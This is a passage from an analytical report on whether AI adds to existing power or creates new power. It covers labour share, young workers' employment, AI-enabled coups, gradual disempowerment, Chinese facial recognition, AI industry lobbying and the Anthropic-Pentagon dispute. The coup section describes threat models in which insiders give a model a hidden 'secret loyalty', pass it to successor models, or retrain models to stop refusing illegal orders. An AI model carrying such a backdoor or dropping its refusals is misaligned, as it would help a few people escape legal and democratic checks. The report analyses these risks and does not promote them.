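Most of this decline can't be due to generative AI. The business share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). GDN Online attributes the long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the recent fall also largely predate AI and came from older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and investment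 in equipment, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). He does not regard 50 per cent as a floor for the share.

We also can't tell from the labour share whether machines have become better substitutes for people. In the production formula, an elasticity of 2 combined with two and a half times as much capital per worker would produce the whole fall since 2000. But labour's share also falls if companies raise their prices further above their costs, even if technology doesn't change. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's warning that housing and such markups account for much of the measured rise in capital's share. Sales may also have moved towards companies that spend relatively little of their income on wages, like the superstar firms that Autor and colleagues studied. Nvidia's huge profits could lower the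 labour share in the same way, even if no worker lost a job to AI.

Pay has not recently risen as the simple model predicts. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour in American business rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay and benefits fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation. Oil prices pushed up inflation during that period, so one year's figures are weak evidence of a lasting change.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

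Employment records are a more direct way to look for AI's effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compares each group's employment with its level in November 2022.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. It arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and there was little sign of an effect on basic pay.

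The pattern of job losses is consistent with AI being a cause. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. The gap remained when the economists excluded technology companies and computer jobs, and when they accounted for remote work and higher interest rates.

But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each job requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data, which include few very small firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, dispute the AI explanation altogether. SIEPR, an economic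 policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so a decline that began much earlier would need another cause.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be weak evidence for Trammell and Patel's prediction. Total employment in the payroll data rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations kept pace with their peers elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge people learn from books while making practical experience more valuable. If so, AI still complements experienced workers, and employers still need them. Full automation would require AI to replace them as well.

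## Could AI let a few people rule without needing others?

Workers can strike because employers need them, and soldiers and officials can resist a ruler for the same reason. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the secret police and six colleagues detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Some tank crews changed sides, an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

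Some researchers think AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse, giving rulers a new kind of power. But most of the evidence so far is about existing governments using AI to control people in fairly familiar ways.

### Why rulers have needed other people

No dictator can govern without police officers, censors, analysts and clerks, and any of them may steal, lie or conspire against him. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that the most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, since a general who can win wars can probably mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote people who are loyal but mediocre, and have governed badly as a result.

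Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats could use AI to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them. Autocrats have long watched their subordinates, and AI would make this cheaper, but replacing them with AI would be new.

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. A language model that read 10,000 words a day (about 13,000 tokens) from each person, at $0.10 per million tokens, would cost about 50 cents per person per year. A government still needs people to make arrests, but it no longer needs a large staff to do the reading.

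The value of replacing people is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose a plan fails if any one of n people refuses to take part, and each independently goes along with probability p. The plan then succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

If a plan needs ten people to cooperate, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all ten cooperate is only 35 per cent. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the plan needs only two people, and the chance rises to 81 per cent.

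In a real coup, however, soldiers watch one another and often join whichever side they expect to win, so their decisions aren't independent. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene. Small groups could therefore take power long before AI, but they needed many others to stand aside and then obey them.

### From replacing people to seizing power

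Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the best-known argument that AI could end this dependence. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials, analysts and engineers.
2. Armies, governments and companies put these systems in place of people, because they are cheaper or because a rival is doing the same.
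3. One person or a small group gains control of enough of the systems.
4. That group uses them to seize a government, or to escape the limits on an office it already holds, and nobody who could stop it by refusing is left.

The third step could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly require military AI to obey him personally instead of the law. Somebody with access to a model during its training could also give it a *secret loyalty*, so that it behaves normally until the person it serves needs it. If that model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons, while everybody else has only weaker ones.

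Secret loyalties are the route most open to company insiders, who have access to a model before any government installs it. A head of state has less need for secrecy because he can already give orders. He could replace reluctant officers with AI one at a time and describe each change as modernisation.

Davidson said on episode 46 of AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast, that coups can fail because the rest of society won't cooperate. A new ruler with 50,000 armed robots could hold the capital, but he would need power stations, hospitals and ports to keep working. If people run them, a general strike could still bring him down. A small group could therefore rule without needing others only if AI replaced workers across much of the economy, or at least in enough essential services, as well as in the army.

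The weakest premise is that the machines will obey. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to make the same choice. If they would all refuse an illegal order, a coup could be harder than it is now. Suppose the plan above needs two people and one AI model, and the model has only a 10 per cent chance of going along:

| Who has to cooperate | Chance of success |
|---|---|
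| Ten people | 35% |
| Two people and an AI model that always obeys | 81% |
| Two people and an AI model that usually refuses illegal orders | 8% |

This is why 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law and auditing models for secret loyalties. But someone with a model's files and enough computing power may be able to train it to stop refusing illegal orders, which the plotters of 1991 could not do with their tank crews. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends heavily on who can change the models that armies and governments use, and whether anyone else would notice.

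### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people might also lose their influence slowly, without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, the institution that relied on them has less reason to respond to their interests.

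The process could reinforce itself. Companies that replaced workers would grow and gain influence over governments. Governments that drew their taxes from those companies would protect them, and people with less income would have less say over both. Each decision might be sensible on its own, since a company that kept its human staff could lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a sudden leap in AI or any attempt by AI systems to seize power.

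Elections might continue even if a few people ruled. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup paper, described such a future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, candidates compete to offer the best material benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

Oil-rich governments are a partial precedent, because they have been able to do without most of their citizens' taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions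 were already strong. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies might similarly become less responsive to its citizens, though not necessarily. AI would give rulers a new kind of power only if it also replaced their soldiers and officials, whom oil-rich governments still need.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because gradual change gives people many chances to react. Voters who still have influence in 2030 could use it to tax AI companies, or to require human officials in courts and the police. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition makes such rules expensive for any country that adopts them alone. But many countries already accept expensive rules, such as labour laws and pollution limits, despite competition.

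It is also unclear who would end up with the power. In Hadshar's scenario, a few people do. In other versions, AI systems run companies and ministries that nobody really controls. Humanity as a whole would then lose power without any person gaining it. That outcome is neither an add-on nor a new source as defined here, because both require somebody to gain power.

### Estimates of how likely this is

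*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The author, who uses the name nonplus on the forum LessWrong, assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

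Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two most likely routes are an autocratic country pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI and a democratic leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent. A company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and use the police and army to stop it, whereas a president or general secretary already commands those forces.

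These figures come mainly from one person's judgement. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the results have wide ranges. Splitting a question into steps can reveal a mistake in the reasoning, but it doesn't add data, and it can magnify small differences of opinion. If a route requires four things to happen, and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the route has a probability of about 6 per cent. If each has a 65 per cent chance, the probability rises to about 18 per cent.

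The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives the first a 70 per cent chance, and the second a 60 per cent chance if the first happens, would multiply all three figures to get just under 10 per cent. The overall chance could be somewhat higher, because power might also become this concentrated if one of the assumptions failed.

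Two other forecasts concern related events:

| Forecaster | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | If superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | About 23% |
| Davidson | People use AI to stage a coup | Next 30 years | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI becomes powerful enough to overthrow the government | Within a year, without a slowdown | About 33% |

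Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate for a coup in one country. This is less extreme than the event nonplus considers, because other countries would remain independent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports an estimate from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano was forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether a person will use it to take power.

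Christiano also undermines one of nonplus's assumptions. He thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A ruler who replaced his generals with a superintelligence might lose control of the country to it. 80,000 Hours suggests that this fear could deter people from trying. Solving alignment would remove that deterrent along with the danger.

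If nonplus is roughly right about the routes, AI could create a new kind of power that mostly goes to people who are already powerful. A head of government who no longer needs officers or officials belongs in the top right of the table at the start of this report, as an incumbent who gains by new means. The company-led routes could instead bring an entrant to power, but nonplus considers them less likely. nonplus's ranking of the routes seems more reliable than the percentages, because it rests on the easily checked fact that governments have armies and AI companies don't.

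### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on how AI has affected a regime's power comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) asked whether facial recognition had helped the government suppress protest, and whether the government's purchases of the technology had helped the AI industry.

The study combined three kinds of data. News records documented 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. A finance ministry database of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 showed when local police had bought facial recognition. Records of the facial recognition companies' software showed how many new products they developed, and for whom.

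Local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area, along with more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. Places with a lot of unrest may differ in other ways, so the economists also used the weather to test whether unrest led to the purchases. The weather affects how likely people are to protest but has no other obvious effect on police budgets.

They also used weather to test whether the technology deterred protest. Weather had less effect on unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition, which suggests that it did. To illustrate with invented numbers, favourable weather might raise the chance of a protest from 10 to 16 per cent in cities with little of the technology, but only from 10 to 12 per cent in cities with a lot.

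The AI companies that won contracts also gained. They produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Other AI companies suffered no detectable harm. Beraja and his co-authors concluded that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because unrest leads to purchases that help suppress unrest and pay for better AI.

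The evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest is less direct than the evidence on purchases. Cities that bought a lot of facial recognition may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time, though the economists tried to account for differences such as local wealth. The unrest data come from news reports, so better censorship could look like fewer protests. The study also covers only one country and one technology, which identifies faces but doesn't make decisions.

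*AI-tocracy* is strong evidence that AI can strengthen an existing government. The Communist Party already ruled China and already had police and informants. Facial recognition helped the police find people, but the government still depended on officers to make arrests. Telephone tapping could be described in the same way.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023), by the same team, reported that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years when they faced unrest at home.

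Other researchers doubt that AI helps autocrats this much. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One plausible weakness is a lack of honest data. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a model trained on what they say in public may be poor at predicting what they will do once they stop being afraid.

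Citizens can use AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, says AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) expects that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their own past statements. These uses would help most in countries where people can act on what they learn, for example by voting a politician out. In China, a protester who learns of an official's corruption may still face cameras on every street.

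### Would institutions give up their people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the more dramatic forecasts misunderstand how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Invention can be very fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change their procedures, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

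Their main precedent is electricity. Factories took about forty years to get large gains from it, because owners had to learn that swapping one big steam engine for one big electric motor achieved little and that they should redesign the building around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimates that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, although it seemed to be spreading much faster than electricity had and about 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024.

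Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Armies have similar reasons to be careful with a machine that decides when to shoot. They also distinguish capability from power. A system has no power until somebody gives it access to money, weapons or authority, and people can limit that access no matter how capable the system is.

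Officials may also resist technology that threatens them, even in an autocracy. China's Zero Trust system used AI to look for corruption by comparing more than 150 government databases. Chen (2019) reported in the South China Morning Post that it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 but ran in only about 30 counties and cities, and that some local governments had switched it off. American agencies in the 1970s similarly blocked computer systems that would have taken away their independence.

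This is good evidence that officials won't all be replaced quickly, but a ruler doesn't need to replace all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest premise is that slow adoption across the economy means slow adoption in the institutions that matter for political power. Hospitals and factories could take forty years to reorganise while a president automated the palace guard, the intelligence service and a few army units in five. War can also speed up adoption. Ukraine made drones central to its army within about three years of Russia's 2022 invasion, although people still pilot most of them.

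*AI as Normal Technology* still allows for power to become concentrated by familiar means. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality, mass surveillance and AI that helps authoritarian governments, and consider these more pressing than a sudden catastrophe. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, as a safety measure, would make those organisations more powerful. If they are right that change will be slow, then for a long time AI will mostly add to the power of governments and companies that still need people.

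A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would still depend on other people. He would need chips, electricity, repairs and new models, and almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese. A dictator elsewhere who ran his administration on a foreign company's AI could lose access overnight. He could avoid that by running an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, but it would be some months behind the best models. He would still have to replace worn-out chips, which TSMC and a few other suppliers could refuse to sell him. An American president would have far better access to the technology, but would still need a company that makes the models to cooperate, or some way of forcing it to.

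## Do AI companies gain power over governments, or governments over them?

A government that relies on an AI company may have to accept its terms, but the company also relies on laws that the government can change. The loop mentioned earlier, in which companies use market power to gain political power and then use that to protect their market power, comes from Zingales's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). He called it the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

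In his account, market power helps a company in politics partly because officials may hope for a job in business later, and only a company that looks certain to survive can credibly offer one. At the height of the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was worth little because the bank might have failed, while JPMorgan Chase looked safe. A company with a very profitable position also has more to lose from a hostile law. The East India Company started in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly and kept at least part of it for 233 years. It took over a rival, lent the British Treasury £3.2 million, and repeatedly lobbied and bribed politicians.

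Dahl's measure of power helps to explain why size matters. A political campaign pays for itself if

M × V > L

where M is how much the campaign raises the chance of the result the company wants, V what that result is worth to the company, and L the cost of the campaign. Suppose a law would cost an industry $1 billion and a campaign against it costs $10 million. A company with half the industry's sales would save $500 million, so the campaign pays if it improves the chance of blocking the law by more than 2 percentage points. A company with 5 per cent of sales would save only $50 million and would need more than 20 points.

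### Lobbying

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years, so the two incumbents together still spent twice as much as the two entrants.

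Lobbying spending kept growing over the summer. The watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

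These amounts are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Zingales noted that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. At its first-half rate, Anthropic would spend about $7 million on lobbying in a year, or 0.01 per cent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Zingales offered two explanations for why companies spend so little. The public is badly organised, so companies can often win without much effort. Officials may also fear that businesses will refuse to hire them later, and that threat requires no spending if the company never has to carry it out. He therefore preferred to judge companies' power by what they get from governments rather than by what they spend.

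AI companies face organised opposition. A Gallup poll found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and about half of them aim to reduce its harms. Many bills never become law, but the companies have evidently not kept AI's harms off the congressional agenda.

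### How the candidates fared in November

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, by the Campaign Legal Center's count. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

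The cryptocurrency industry spent more than twice as much, $170 million according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. AI companies copied its method of building up a large fund, rewarding friendly politicians and frightening the rest. AI made some of the donors rich, but they spent the money on ordinary political advertising.

The AI money also went to opposing sides. A network of super PACs called Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who were rich long before ChatGPT, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026) explained in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network was meant partly to punish politicians who push for state AI rules. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards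 and has substantial backing from Anthropic, which gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First supported him and Leading the Future opposed him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

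The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The table uses figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, to show how AI-funded groups did in seven of those races. Some of the money went to the candidates' earlier primaries.

| Race | What the group did | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
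|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future supported Darline Graham | $4.1 million | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future supported Mike Rogers | $1.0 million | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First supported Rhett Marques | $960,000 | No |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future supported Susan Collins | $810,000 | No |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First opposed Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Yes |
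| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 | No |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First supported Pete Ricketts | $263,000 | Yes |

About $7.4 million of this money backed the losing side, and less than $900,000 backed the winning side. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, which would increase the amount that backed the losing side.

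A network's overall win rate can look much better if it backs candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in such seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, because a small donation to a candidate who is going to win anyway rewards a friend and improves the donor's record. In Dahl's terms, such a donation shows no power over the result.

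The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, either. Every candidate in the table whom these groups supported was a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Some of these candidates might have lost by more without the money. But Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so her association with the industry may have lost her votes. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election night.

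The industry gave way to voters in this episode. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Any rich industry could have used the same leverage, and the crypto industry used more of it. The Campaign Legal Center thinks AI donors did better with President Trump. They helped pay for his inauguration, and the group argues that they gained influence over policy in return.

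Zingales's loop is also weaker while AI companies disagree. He thought that concentration makes an industry more powerful partly because fewer rivals lobby against each other. OpenAI's president and Anthropic supported opposite sides. If one company came to dominate AI, it would have more money and face less opposition.

### Choosing who gets a model

An AI company's model may be another political resource, one that donors to super PACs lack. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could make their software more secure. A private company was therefore deciding which organisations would get a head start in defending themselves.

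Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the selected organisations may have kept an advantage in hacking for longer than in other work.

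A company that supplies a useful AI model has power over a customer only if it can change the customer's behaviour by threatening to take the model away. The threat is stronger the longer the customer would need to replace the model. Suppose a model saves a bank $100 million a year. If a rival will offer an equally good one in two months, losing access would cost the bank about $17 million, so the bank should not give up more than that to keep the model. If no replacement will arrive for two years, the loss would be $200 million.

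Anthropic could decide which organisations got Mythos Preview in April because it controlled the only copies. A rich company without AI could have had some of the same leverage. Security firms that find a serious flaw have long decided whom to warn first, and some firms sell such discoveries to governments. But knowing about one flaw lets a firm help or harm only the users of one product, while a model can be used to search any software for flaws. Anthropic's control over access is the closest an entrant has come so far to gaining power by new means, though rivals' progress and Anthropic's own later release made it short-lived.

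### Keeping a model inside the company

A company could also keep a model to itself. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their employer could release its strongest model safely, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

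OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

A company that withholds a model from release could gain an advantage over a government in two ways. It could use the model while officials had only the public versions, as in one route to a coup that Davidson and his co-authors described. Officials would also have to rely on the company to tell them what it had built.

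Companies without AI have long had the second advantage. Zingales cites the chemical company DuPont, which hid information and used trade secret law to delay, by more than 30 years, its liability for polluting the water near a West Virginia factory. The first advantage would be new, but it requires a model that does what the company wants. If OpenAI and Anthropic are holding models back because they can't control them, those models are poorly suited to gaining power.

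Money also limits how long a company can withhold a model. Anthropic's compute contracts are expensive, and it can't charge customers for a model they can't use. The company could justify the expense if the model made its other products much better, but a company that withheld every improvement would soon lose customers to its rivals. No government has yet visibly made a concession because of a withheld model, so for now such a model is only a base of power in Dahl's sense.

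### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most direct contest between a state and an AI company began with a contract. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was using Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what a court later found about the next steps:

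- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked most of the measures in March. In August she ruled that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on the use of AI.

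The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one that a 2018 law on the security of government purchases allowed the department to exclude Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

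Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks it will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

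Neither side gave way on the terms. Anthropic has kept its two prohibitions, and the department has said it no longer uses Anthropic's products. By Dahl's definition, the department had no power over Anthropic's terms, since Anthropic did not do what the department demanded. But the department could penalize Anthropic for refusing, and it could get AI without accepting Anthropic's conditions.

The department could more easily remove Claude because it had other suppliers. It had already turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI quickly made another deal with it after the break with Anthropic. If only one company had made models good enough for military work, the department would have had a much harder choice. Competition between AI companies therefore protects governments as well as customers.

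Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. It lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue. The supply chain label was a bigger danger because it could have forced every military contractor to stop using Claude. Anthropic was still able to list on the stock market in November.

Any rich company can turn down a government contract, so most of Anthropic's leverage was familiar. Its control over the model's behaviour was new, and that worried the judges in the majority. They thought the department had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. An AI developer can train a model to refuse particular orders and can change its behaviour in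 a later version, whereas a rifle maker has no say in what an army does with its rifles.

This has a partial precedent. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink internet service around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Starlink is a live service, so its owner could withhold it from a particular military operation. AI could extend that kind of control to many more decisions, but here that control gave the state a reason to remove the supplier.

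Zingales worried about both states and companies being too strong. He wanted a "goldilocks" balance, in which the state can enforce the law but can't take whatever it likes from companies. Anthropic warns that the appeals court's decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, it will mainly benefit an incumbent state using its powers as a buyer.

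### A request to stop research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, is part of the same department. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government that their models had helped them find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In early December 2026 the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

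The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

So far the companies have given way on secrecy but not, at least in public, on the research itself. The NSA seems to have made a request rather than an order. The companies had made discoveries the agency cared about and could make more. But they had also seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused another part of the Defense Department, so even a request put some pressure on them.

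People without AI or great wealth have been in a similar position. When university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA worried about losing control of the subject. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The researchers had leverage because they knew things the agency wanted to keep secret. A rich company could have hired such people, but AI lets a company look for new weaknesses without depending on a few experts.

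*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, the NSA and the companies control this knowledge only temporarily.

### Selling chips to China

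States have more lasting leverage over physical goods that cross their borders. Companies in other countries control several bottlenecks in chip-making, and Akimitsu points out that a government's competition authority can do little about them. Governments use export controls and subsidies for domestic industry instead.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the American government told the company it would need a licence to sell even that chip there. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, after first asking for 20 per cent, according to Trump.

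The government allowed sales it had stopped on security grounds, and Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, agreed to share its revenue for permission to sell its own product. The government's leverage came from its legal control of exports, and it would have had the same leverage over a maker of aircraft engines or machine tools. During the Cold War, American officials similarly decided which computers companies could sell to the Soviet Union. Nvidia's main argument was that Chinese customers would otherwise buy from Chinese rivals, and exporters of many other products have made the same case.

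The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter ending in October 2025, although the American government had allowed it to sell far more.

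## Which measurements would tell the two apart?

People who argue about AI and power often cite market shares, or indexes built from them, but these figures can't show whether AI adds to existing power or creates a new source of it. For example, Nvidia's share of the AI chip market didn't show that two governments could keep its H20 chip out of China.

### Why concentration figures are not enough

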